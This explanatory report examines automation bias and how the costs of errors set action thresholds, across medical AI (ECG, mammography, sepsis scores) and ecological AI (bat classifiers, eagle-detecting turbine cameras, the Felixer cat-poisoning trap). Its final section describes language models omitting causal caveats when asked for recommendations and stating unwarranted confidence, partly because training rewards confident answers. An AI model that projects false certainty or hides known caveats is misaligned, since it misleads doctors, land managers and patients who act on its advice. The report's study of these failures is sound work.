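# Risks of confident AI advice in medical and ecological decisions

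## Automation bias and the uses of AI advice in medicine and ecology

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists first described it in the 1990s, in research on cockpit computers. It now matters in medicine and in applied ecology, which serves conservation and land management, because people in both fields have begun to rely on artificial intelligence (AI). Here, AI advice means any output of an AI system that a person may act on, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, a species name or a recommended action. Much of it comes with no indication of how likely it is to be wrong.

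Electrocardiogram machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, often print a diagnosis along with the tracing. One such diagnosis is atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. A doctor who accepts it may prescribe one drug to steady the rhythm and another to thin the blood. Blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, so a wrong diagnosis can expose the patient to that risk for no benefit. *Black Box Warning*, a commentary on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of tracings on which the software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the mistake in a quarter of cases, and in 10% it led to unnecessary drugs. This software is older and simpler than today's AI, but a doctor can prescribe on the basis of either one's output in the same way.

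In ecology, AI advice moves more slowly and passes through more people. Volunteers for the British Bat Survey leave sound recorders out at night. An algorithm, BatDetect2, converts the recordings into images of the sound and labels each call with a species and a percentage, such as "common pipistrelle, 75%" or "common pipistrelle, 95%". Ecologists review the uncertain calls. The Bat Conservation Trust, a charity, processes the data and calculates national population trends, which inform the conservation status assessments Britain uses in national and international reporting. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, present the survey as a model of careful practice, but people who read the final trends still don't hear the recordings behind them.

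Four main kinds of system give such advice. Image readers look for disease in X-rays, scans and endoscopy video. Risk-scoring tools turn a patient's records into a number or an alarm. Species classifiers name the animal or plant in a photograph or sound recording. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, give prose answers to questions on almost any subject.

Doctors have adopted AI quickly. The American Medical Association's (AMA) *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of US physicians surveyed in early 2026 used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Most of that use is documentation and summarizing, so the figure overstates AI's role in diagnosis. But in the full results, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), nearly 40% of respondents used AI to summarize research and standards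 of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on a survey in which many physicians used AI to make clinical decisions. A study that the Harvard Gazette covered in October counted 556,200 doctors using AI. More importantly, Newsroom America's *Study* (2026) adds that many were asking about subjects outside their own expertise, where they are presumably least able to notice a bad answer.

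Patients also consult AI, though the AMA survey covers only physicians' views of this. Physicians assume that their patients ask AI about health, and most don't mind within limits, but nearly half would never want a patient to use it to interpret radiology or pathology results. Patients also receive AI advice indirectly, through their doctors. Kikuchi (2026) reports in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* that 72% of US adults call it extremely or very important that a provider tell them when this happens. In ecology, the users include researchers, charities, government agencies and volunteers. Ammar and colleagues describe uptake there as rapid and "largely ungated", with easy interfaces attracting non-specialists.

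### Origins in aviation research

In the late twentieth century the aviation industry gave computers more and more of the work of flying, partly because investigators attributed so many accidents to human error. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, wanted to know what new errors the computers might cause. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two kinds. A commission error is a mistake a person makes by following wrong automated advice, without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a doctor treats a healthy heart because of a printout. An omission error is a failure to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a doctor misses a real abnormality because the printout reads "normal."

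In Skitka's main experiment, 80 students worked at a simulated flight display. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right, so the students could catch every error by checking the display.

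Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. They guessed that the aid caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%, so overestimating its accuracy does not explain why they followed it.

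Students with the aid still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for those without it. By a rough calculation from the averages, the aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and led to about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If the students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped improving their overall scores once it failed on roughly one event in five. This calculation treats every event as equally serious, which is reasonable for a laboratory task but much less so for patient care.

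In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to Okumura's summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency (slack monitoring of the machine) from bias (taking its advice without independent verification). In this account, both result from the way people allocate attention, so people check least when they are busiest.

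Besides following AI advice that is wrong (overreliance), people can reject advice that is right (underreliance). A randomized trial with emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen provides a clear example of underreliance. It tested software that listened to calls and raised an alert if it detected a cardiac arrest. The software detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, suggests that the dispatchers distrusted alerts that came without reasons, but also mentions the software's relatively high number of false alerts. No one has studied which explanation is correct. If false alerts were the cause, the dispatchers' caution was at least partly sensible.

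In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) examined automation bias in clinical decision support, the software that advises doctors on diagnosis and prescribing. They screened 13,821 papers and included 74. They found that most research showed better overall performance with such software but often overlooked the new errors it introduced. Inexperience, trust in the system, workload and time pressure all affected how readily people followed bad advice.

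Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, the doctoral thesis behind the review, pooled four healthcare experiments, three on electrocardiograms and one on drug orders. Participants who received wrong computer advice erred in 231 of 427 decisions, or 54%, while those without computer advice erred in 172 of 407, or 42%. After weighting the studies, Goddard estimated that wrong advice increased the risk of error by 26%, with a plausible range from 11% to 44%. Because participants made so many errors without advice, a count of how often people agree with a faulty system will exaggerate automation bias unless it is compared with how often they would have erred alone.

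The averages also don't show some drastic decisions. In one of the four experiments, 17 of 56 doctors who saw a false computer reading recommended urgent revascularization, a procedure to reopen blocked heart arteries. Without the reading, 5 of 49 did.

Goddard regarded another measure as cleaner, in which people give an answer, see the advice, then answer again. In four studies of this design, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. They also often switched from wrong to right. In one of the studies, clinicians went from 29% correct to 50% correct after using the system, even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong. Goddard also cautioned that few of the studies were designed to measure automation bias. In most, researchers came across it while investigating something else.

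### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast screening gave medicine its first large test of automated advice in daily use. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether any of them needs a closer look. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the software in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, raised its payment for readings that used the software. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients, and the technology was costing more than $400 million a year.

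The early evidence for computer-aided detection came from laboratory tests, which showed that the software could mark known cancers on selected images. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied ordinary American practice between 2003 and 2009. They compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists had read with the software and 129,807 read without it, and used cancer registries to identify the women diagnosed with cancer within a year.

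| Measure | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers caught) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The software improved none of these figures. Its use was associated with more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early, non-invasive growth, but not of invasive cancer. The last row of the table is troubling because it compares the same radiologists with and without the software. Lehman and colleagues urged caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup and the mammograms were not randomly assigned. An earlier pooled analysis of ten studies, which they cite, found that the software led radiologists to recall more women for further tests without a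 significant increase in cancers found.

The software delivered little of the benefit that laboratory tests had promised, partly because its false marks far outnumber the additional cancers it reveals. Even if it raised detection by a fifth, as its most optimistic supporters claim, it would reveal only about one cancer among 1,000 women that the radiologist would have missed. It would also place between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks, which the radiologist would have to dismiss while still acting on the correct one. This sorting is most of the work, but a laboratory test of whether the software can mark a cancer does not include it.

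Omission errors may explain the rest. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal when the software had left it unmarked. Some radiologists had come to treat the lack of a mark as evidence that nothing was wrong, although the software's makers intended it as a second look.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomized trial, concluded that one reader with the software could be an alternative to two readers without it. The software may have been better suited to replacing a second reader than to improving the performance of a single one. The American data did not support the trial's further suggestion that the software could help a single reader find more cancers.

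Commenting on the Lehman study in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton argued that large studies should prove that a technology works in practice before society invests in it broadly. Modern AI readers have since done better in a large Swedish trial, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, so the failure of the older software does not mean that machine reading fails in general.

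### Where the process fails

Three things can go wrong when a person uses AI advice to make a decision: the system gives a wrong answer, the answer includes no sign of doubt, and the person fails to catch the error. People often treat these as one problem.

The Epic Sepsis Model was often wrong. It is a risk score that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could not have discovered these error rates through vigilance at the bedside, because they see alerts one patient at a time and the rates only become clear across thousands of patients.

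Leaving out doubt is a separate fault from poor calibration, in which stated confidence doesn't match the actual rate of right answers. A system can be uncertain and still produce an answer that sounds sure. Okumura gave four language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models pointed out this problem in at least 91.7% of responses when asked for academic scrutiny, but in at most 18.3% when asked for practical advice on the same numbers. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationship brought the warning back in at least 71.4% of cases, so the models could evidently produce the caveat but usually left it out when the user wanted a recommendation. Doctors and land managers usually want recommendations too, though the size of the effect may differ for them because Okumura's scenarios concerned companies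 adopting AI.

Language models also make errors harder to catch. Okumura notes that their fluent explanations make them seem credible, and that they use the same voice on every subject, so the prose does little to help users tell a model's strong areas from its weak ones. Users of an older aid at least knew that it read only heart tracings.

All three faults can occur in a single case. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a case in which a usually reliable system receives an input unlike anything in its training data and confidently predicts a low risk of malignancy. A busy clinician accepts the prediction without question and stops considering alternatives. The system's good record is part of the problem, because people are least likely to catch errors in automation that has mostly been right.

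The British Bat Survey has some protection at each of these points: researchers tested and published the algorithm, each species name comes with a percentage, and ecologists check the output. But these protections are not independent, because the ecologists concentrate on uncertain calls and on species that are rare or hard to identify. They are therefore least likely to notice a wrong name when it has a high percentage and everyone expects to find that species.

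## How the costs of errors set the threshold for acting

The percentages in the British Bat Survey are useful only to someone who knows the action threshold, which is the probability above which acting has a lower expected cost than not acting. The threshold depends on the costs of false positives, which report something absent, such as sepsis in a patient who has an ordinary infection, and false negatives, which miss something present. These costs are rarely equal, so the threshold is rarely 50%.

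### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a patient has sepsis with probability p, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Treatment is a mistake only if the patient does not have sepsis, which has a probability of 1 − p. If an unneeded treatment costs C_FP, the expected cost of treating is (1 − p) × C_FP. Withholding treatment is a mistake only if the patient does have sepsis, so if a missed case costs C_FN, the expected cost of withholding is p × C_FN. Treating is the cheaper choice when

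(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The costs can be in dollars, deaths or any other unit, because only their ratio affects the answer.

Suppose that missing a case of sepsis does 20 times as much harm as an unneeded treatment. The threshold for treating is then a sepsis probability of 1 / (1 + 20), or about 4.8%, so a doctor should treat even a patient with a 5% chance of having it. The threshold is much higher for a machine that poisons feral cats if poisoning a native animal does 50 times as much harm as letting a cat go. It is 50 / (50 + 1), or about 98%, so the machine should not poison an animal that has a 95% chance of being a feral cat.

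A bare answer can mislead even when it is probably right. Suppose an AI system calculates an 8% chance of sepsis and prints "no sepsis" because 8% is less than half. Among 100 such patients the label is right for 92, so an ordinary accuracy test would count it as a success. But if an unneeded treatment costs one unit and a missed case costs 20, leaving all 100 untreated costs 160, while treating them all costs 92. The doctor can't tell this from "no sepsis," because the system would print the same words for a patient with a 0.1% risk. Given the probability, the doctor can compare it with a treatment threshold, and can raise that threshold for a frail patient who would tolerate the drugs badly.

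Correct decisions do have costs in practice. Treating real sepsis exposes the patient to side effects, and some patients die anyway. The formula still works if C_FN stands for the harm that treatment would have prevented, and C_FP for the harm that treatment adds when a patient doesn't need it. If treatment prevented only half the harm assumed above, the cost ratio would fall from 20 to 10 and the threshold would rise to 9.1%, so the patient with an 8% risk would be better off without treatment.

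### Base rates and the eagle detector

The formula needs a probability that its user can trust. The probability that a given alarm is right depends on both the system's accuracy and the base rate, which is how common the condition or species is among the cases examined, so accuracy alone is not enough.

IdentiFlight is a camera system for wind farms that tracks birds up to a kilometer away, identifies them with AI, and can order a turbine to stop when an eagle comes too close. *Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines* (Duerr, Parsons and colleagues, 2023) reports a year-long test of the system at the Manzana wind project in California. The system logged its stop orders without slowing any turbines, and raptor biologists independently identified the birds from the images. IdentiFlight correctly identified 77% of eagles and 85% of non-eagles.

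Those rates sound respectable, but only about 7% of the records showed eagles. Out of 1,000 records, roughly 73 would show an eagle, and the system would label 56 of them correctly. The other 927 would show ravens, other birds or objects such as planes, and it would label 137 of those as eagles. So of 193 "eagle" labels, 56 would be right, or 29%. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of eagles that the system identifies and f the share of non-eagles that it labels as eagles, then

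share of "eagle" labels that are right = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

IdentiFlight's makers changed the software several times during the year, so readers can see the base rate and the error rates change separately. The table gives percentages calculated from the counts for three of the five periods.

| Period | Eagles among records | Eagles identified correctly | Non-eagles identified correctly | "Eagle" labels that were right |
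|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2018, original software | 6.5% | 91% | 85% | 30% |
| September–October 2018, first neural network | 7.2% | 69% | 96% | 55% |
| April–June 2019, upgraded network | 2.1% | 90% | 84% | 11% |

The system was about equally accurate in the first and last periods. But eagles' share of the records was two-thirds smaller in the last period, and the chance that an "eagle" label was right fell from 30% to 11%. An operator could not have seen this drop from the accuracy figures alone.

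Over the whole year the system issued 5,439 stop orders for non-eagles and 850 for eagles. Most of the false orders were for common ravens, which an earlier winter survey found to be more than 140 times as numerous as golden eagles in the southern California deserts. The software was supposed to order a stop only when its confidence that the target was an eagle exceeded 89%, yet fewer than one order in seven was for an eagle. This may be partly because the cameras recorded each bird about once a second, which gave a raven many chances to score above 89%. Whatever the cause, that confidence figure could not have been used as p in the threshold formula.

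Six false orders for every correct one is not necessarily too many. The average order lasted 3.6 minutes, in which one of Manzana's turbines could generate at most 90 kilowatt-hours, about as much electricity as an American home uses in three days. Orders for non-eagles totaled 301 turbine-hours, less than 0.2% of the year for the 21 turbines involved. Extra wear and the price of the system add to the cost. A harder problem is that most of the eagles were in little danger. Only 13 orders, about one for every 480 others, were for eagles that entered the space swept by a turbine's blades, and another 73 were for eagles that came within 100 meters of it.

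To use the formula, someone must decide whether one such eagle is worth 480 brief stops, which is a question of values. Duerr and colleagues suggest that operators can adjust the balance of errors to their own tolerance for risk. But an operator loses money on every stop, while a dead eagle harms it only through legal liability and damage to its reputation. An operator's threshold could therefore be too high for everyone else. Avangrid, the wind company that funded the study, employs two of its authors.

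The California test couldn't show whether stopping turbines saves eagles, because no turbine stopped. At the Top of the World wind farm in Wyoming, turbines stopped when the system was at least 90% confident and the bird was close or approaching fast. McClure, Roleck and colleagues (2021), in *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*, reported that deaths fell by 82% (range 75% to 89%) relative to a nearby wind farm without the system. The number of stops also increased markedly (McClure, 2021).

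Huso and Dalthorp (2023), in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate*, argued that the original team had ignored normal year-to-year variation and drawn a causal conclusion from one site in one year. Their corrected estimate was a 50% fall in eagle deaths, with a range from an 89% fall to a 159% rise. The original team replied in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations, and disregards realities* (2023) that this recalculation had left out the comparison site. They also pointed to their earlier update, *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2022), which used more data and put the fall at 85%, but with a range of 12% to 100%.

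The wide range is more believable than the original narrow one because so few birds are involved. Searchers found 18 dead eagles at the site in the four years before the system was running and two in the 16 months after it was fully installed. At the comparison site, they found seven before and four after. Part of the 85% reduction comes from the apparent rise in the comparison site's death rate. Compared only with its own earlier rate, the Wyoming site's estimated death rate fell by about two-thirds, from 4.5 eagles a year to 1.5. Deaths probably fell, but nobody can yet say precisely by how much.

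### The Felixer and the cost of poisoning the wrong animal

The Felixer is a box that stands beside a track and sprays passing feral cats with a gel containing the poison sodium fluoroacetate (1080). The cat licks the gel off its fur and usually dies within hours. Early models identify a cat from the size, shape and speed of whatever crosses their laser beams, and newer ones add an AI camera. The Felixer acts without human approval, and so does IdentiFlight once an operator connects it to the turbine controls. Someone therefore has to set the threshold for both devices in advance, whereas a doctor who has a probability can set one for each patient.

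In *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps*, Pedler, Read and colleagues (2024) ran up to nine of the devices in the Strzelecki Desert for 30 months. The devices recorded 17,425 passing animals and objects and fired at 304: 292 cats, a fox, nine kangaroos, a bilby (a burrowing marsupial about the size of a rabbit) and a tumbleweed. Cats passed 1,144 times, so the devices did not fire on about three-quarters of those passes. Their target specificity, the share of non-targets they did not fire at, was 99.93%.

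Cats made up 6.6% of everything the Felixers recorded, close to the eagles' share of the California records. Yet 96% of the Felixers' shots were at a cat or a fox, while only 29% of IdentiFlight's "eagle" labels were right. The Felixer achieves this by holding fire on most of its targets, which makes sense for a device that fires poison. The 99.93% figure slightly overstates its performance, because the non-targets include more than 2,000 vehicles and thousands of mice and pieces of blowing debris.

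In the strictest mode, the devices fired at 0.41% of passing kangaroos and about 21% of cats. In a looser mode, they fired at 2.25% of kangaroos and about 41% of cats. If equal numbers of each walk past, the looser mode fires at about 11 more cats for each additional kangaroo. It is therefore the better choice if shooting a kangaroo does less harm than missing 11 cats, and the worse choice at the invented ratio of 50 to 1, where shooting one kangaroo is as bad as missing 50 cats. The figure of 11 is rough because it rests on only nine shots at kangaroos.

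The true ratio depends on which animal the device hits. Pedler and colleagues estimate that a 25-kilogram red kangaroo would have to swallow the contents of ten cartridges to reach the dose that kills half of animals that size. The shots in the desert therefore probably did little harm. Eastern grey kangaroos are far more sensitive. According to the toxicity figures used in a Tasmanian trial, a single cartridge holds the equivalent dose for an eastern grey of about 28 kilograms. A threshold that is right for one species could therefore be badly wrong for the other.

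Missing a cat is a fairly minor error because the cat often comes back. When one got into a fenced reserve for native mammals, a Felixer photographed it six times without firing and killed it on the seventh pass, 30 days after staff first detected it. A single cat can do much more damage inside the fence, so the formula gives a lower threshold for firing there, and the team did use less strict settings than in most of the trial. Less strict settings also increase the risk of shooting native animals, and the one bilby that a Felixer shot was inside the reserve.

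In Tasmania the balance was much worse. Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, set laser-only Felixers to a photo mode that recorded when they would have fired. They were most concerned about quolls, spotted carnivores similar in size to cats, but the devices targeted one of 507 passing spotted-tailed quolls and none of 154 eastern quolls. Quolls have shorter legs than cats and tend to run past, so they cross the beams in a different pattern. The devices targeted 48% of passing cats, but also 23% of 528 passing Tasmanian devils, an endangered species. If cats and devils passed equally often, about a third of the shots at the two species would hit devils.

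One cartridge is unlikely to kill an adult devil. It holds the dose that kills half of devils weighing about 1.9 kilograms, and the smallest independent young weigh a little more than that. Repeated hits could kill larger animals, and smaller doses can cause seizures or leave a devil unable to defend itself. Rickards and colleagues concluded that the device needed changes or careful placement to be safe around devils. Read, a coauthor of both trials, runs the company that makes the device.

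The AI camera may help. In the desert trial, Felixers with the camera fired at 44% of passing cats and at no other animals, though they ran for much less time than the older models. Devils are a separate problem. The Cradle Coast Authority's *Improving Felixer cat control technology for use in Tasmanian Devil habitat* describes a 2024–2026 project to train the camera to recognize them. Land managers cannot currently use Felixers on the Tasmanian mainland.

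The benefit of each shot is uncertain too. On nine occasions a Felixer in the desert fired at a cat wearing a satellite collar, and three times the cat survived. Page's *Deploying AI in the war against feral cats* reports that cat activity fell during a trial of AI-equipped devices in Western Australia in 2025 and 2026. Scientists there are still examining the data, and neighboring cats or foxes may move in when the residents die. If they do, missing a cat does less harm than it seems to, and the threshold for firing should be higher.

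### Permanent, hidden and repeated errors

The formula treats each decision as a single choice between acting and not acting, with known costs. It needs more care when an error is permanent, when people learn of it late, or when the same system repeats it in many places.

A permanent error usually deserves much more weight than one that people can correct. A turbine restarts within minutes, but an eagle that hits its blades may die, so the threshold for stopping should be low. A cat that escapes will probably walk past again, while a devil that dies of poison is a permanent loss to an endangered species, so the threshold for firing the poison should be high. In the electrocardiogram experiment, some doctors recommended urgent revascularization after a false reading. Had the patients been real, correcting the reading later could not have undone the procedure.

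A third choice is often to find out more before doing something permanent. For the patient with an 8% risk of sepsis, treating at once has an expected cost of 0.92 units, because 92% of such patients don't need it. If waiting did no harm, a test that was always right would be worth doing as long as it cost less than that. Real tests are sometimes wrong and sepsis can worsen quickly, so testing is worth less in practice. It is most valuable when the probability is near the threshold, because a patient well above or below it would usually get the same treatment whatever the result.

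Slow feedback makes it hard to discover that a threshold is wrong. A radiologist who overlooks a cancer on a mammogram may not find out until another doctor diagnoses it, if at all. The large American study of computer-aided detection used cancer registries to count such misses. Doctors can also fail to learn from the outcomes they do see.

At the Wyoming wind farm, technicians searched under the turbines every 30 days, so a dead eagle could go uncounted for weeks. The public can take longer to learn of a death. In July 2025, RenewEconomy's *Wind farm bird protection continues to cut eagle deaths* quoted the operator of Tasmania's Cattle Hill wind farm, which uses IdentiFlight, as saying no eagles had died there for more than a year and a half. A compliance report published that November showed a turbine had killed one in October 2024. The outlet added a correction and changed its headline.

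False alarms are usually much easier to notice than misses. An operator can see a turbine stop for a raven, but a missed eagle triggers no alarm. This may encourage people to adjust a system to reduce the errors they can see. In California, the developers used IdentiFlight's first neural network to try to reduce false alarms from ravens. The share of non-eagles labeled as eagles fell from 15% to 4%, but the share of eagles missed rose from 9% to 31%. Biologists could measure both changes because they were checking the images, but an ordinary operator would mainly have noticed the turbines stopping less often.

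Software can also repeat one error in many places. A doctor with poor judgment about sepsis harms only that doctor's patients, but the Epic Sepsis Model could miss the same kinds of cases in every hospital that used it. If its failure rate was similar across those hospitals, they would have found nothing unusual when they compared their results.

The Felixer's makers designed it for the desert, where few native animals resemble a cat in size and movement. *The bush turkey among the cats* (Reardon-Smith, 2025) reports that the early, laser-only version fired on bush turkeys, koalas, wallabies and lambs when land managers took it to places such as Kangaroo Island and the rainforests of north Queensland. Its definition of "cat" fit too many other animals. Every unit sold repeats an error like this, but a developer or buyer can often find it with one good trial, so testing is far more valuable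 before wide use than it would be for a single machine. The number of units can be large. IdentiFlight's developer says that projects on the Australian mainland have proposed more than 500 of its units.

A good trial in one place still isn't enough. IdentiFlight used almost the same confidence cutoff in Wyoming and California, although the Wyoming turbines could stop in as little as 20 seconds and the Californian ones took about 60. The base rate also varies with the local wildlife. Rangers now generally run a new AI-equipped Felixer in camera-only mode for several months, training it on the animals at that site until it stops misidentifying them, and only then load the poison. Some find this frustrating because they expected the product to work without training, and one national parks employee told Reardon-Smith that "no one wants to train the algorithm."

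## Why AI systems state answers with too much confidence

The threshold formula gives a sensible answer only if the probability in it is roughly right. In the sepsis example, a doctor should treat any patient whose risk is above 4.8%. Suppose a language model answers "no sepsis" and states 97% confidence. If that confidence is accurate, the patient's risk is 3%, and the doctor should withhold treatment. But if the model is right in only 85% of the cases where it states 97%, the risk is closer to 15%, about three times the threshold.

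An AI model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Such a model can still be wrong often, as long as its confidence is correspondingly low. Most of the language models that researchers have tested are not well calibrated, and they are usually overconfident.

### Expected calibration error

The most common measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a system's answers into bands by stated confidence, often ten bands of ten percentage points each. In each band they take the gap between average confidence and the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, giving each band a weight equal to its share of all the answers:

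expected calibration error = sum over bands of (answers in band / all answers) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

Suppose a system gives 100 answers. It states 95% confidence in 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%, so the gap is 15 points. It states 70% confidence in the other 40 and gets 26 right, which is 65%, so the gap is 5 points. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so stated confidence was 11 points too high on average.

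The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so an overly cautious system could also score 0.11. Many researchers therefore report average confidence minus accuracy as well. More seriously, a system can score perfectly without helping users judge whether any particular answer is reliable. The system in the example was right 74 times out of 100. If it had stated 74% confidence for every answer, its calibration error would have been zero, but users couldn't have told which answers to check.

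Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a leading model how likely it was to solve each of 87 open problems in mathematics. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 10%, for a calibration error of 0.513. When a solved problem was paired at random with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, so the estimates would still have helped someone decide which problems to try first.

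### Internal probability, stated confidence and tone

People use "confidence" for three different properties of a language model, which often don't match. The first is internal probability. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". The second is stated confidence, the figure the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. The model generates that figure like any other text, so it need not match the internal probability. The third is tone, the wording of the answer, such as "this is" or "this may be". Most users see only the tone, because they never ask for a number.

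A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from its internal probability. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one part of the test, they removed the right answer. There, a small Llama 3 model stated 97% confidence on average, while its internal probability averaged 28%, barely above the 25% of a blind guess among four options. GPT-4o's stated confidence and internal probability nearly agreed, at 86% and 88%, but both were much too high.

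A high probability inside the model doesn't guarantee that its answer is right. When a model chooses from a fixed set of options, the probabilities of the options add up to 100%, so the best of several wrong answers can still get a high probability. A species classifier can have the same problem when a photograph shows an animal that isn't on its list.

Companies' models differ in how often they hedge when they are wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) examined the wrong answers that 18 recent models gave to easy questions. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. An AI judge labeled the answers, and a second judge counted fewer hedges but ranked the companies in the same order. Neither judge labeled the correct answers, so it is unclear whether the models hedge more when they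 are wrong or just as often when they are right.

### How training produces overconfidence

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then train and test it on questions that mostly have an answer. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model trained on these scores should always guess. If the test deducted w points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above w / (1 + w), which is 75% for a three-point penalty. This is the same as the action threshold, except that the test's designer chooses the penalty.

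Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that this kind of training explains why GPT-5 remained confident after they removed the original right answers from medical questions. GPT-5 was well calibrated on the unaltered questions, answering 82.8% correctly with an average stated confidence of 80.9%. When the researchers replaced each right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", GPT-5 chose one of the remaining wrong answers 80.8% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. In a separate test with the right answers in place, warnings that clinical details might be missing barely changed any model's confidence.

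The 80.8% figure probably overstates the fault. A model that knew the missing answer could reasonably conclude that the question had enough information but the list of options was wrong, so "none of these" would have been a fairer choice to offer. But doctors face a similar problem when a patient's disease isn't on the list they are considering, and confidently choosing from that list would be harmful.

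After the first stage of training, developers tune a language model to be a helpful assistant. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the language model until its answers get high scores from the reward model. If people prefer assured answers, the language model learns to sound assured whether or not it is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that Leng and colleagues found that reward models often favor confident responses regardless of correctness.

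Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models a broad multiple-choice exam before and after tuning. Average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but average calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The error increased in all six models, including Gemma 3 27B, where it went from 0.10 to 0.25. Tuning usually combines example answers with approval ratings, so this comparison can't show how much of the increase came from the ratings.

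The same team showed models an answer, presented either as the model's own earlier reply or as a message from the user, and asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. A doctor who reads a model's answer and then types "are you sure?" is asking the model about its own reply, the condition in which confidence was higher.

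Cases unlike the training data make overconfidence worse. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) generated reasoning questions that models were unlikely to have seen. Five models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points. People who answered a sample of the questions were right 66% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o, but estimated their accuracy at 70%. The researchers suggest that a person who sees a Roman emperor's name in a question may realize that they know little Roman history, while a language model has no comparable way to detect gaps in its training data.

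Models are also more overconfident on harder questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34% and the true chance was about 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 81% and the true chance was 92%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but much less than their accuracy did. Doctors are most likely to want advice on hard cases and on subjects outside their expertise, where models will be most overconfident if this pattern holds.

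### Forecasts, health statistics and scientific evidence

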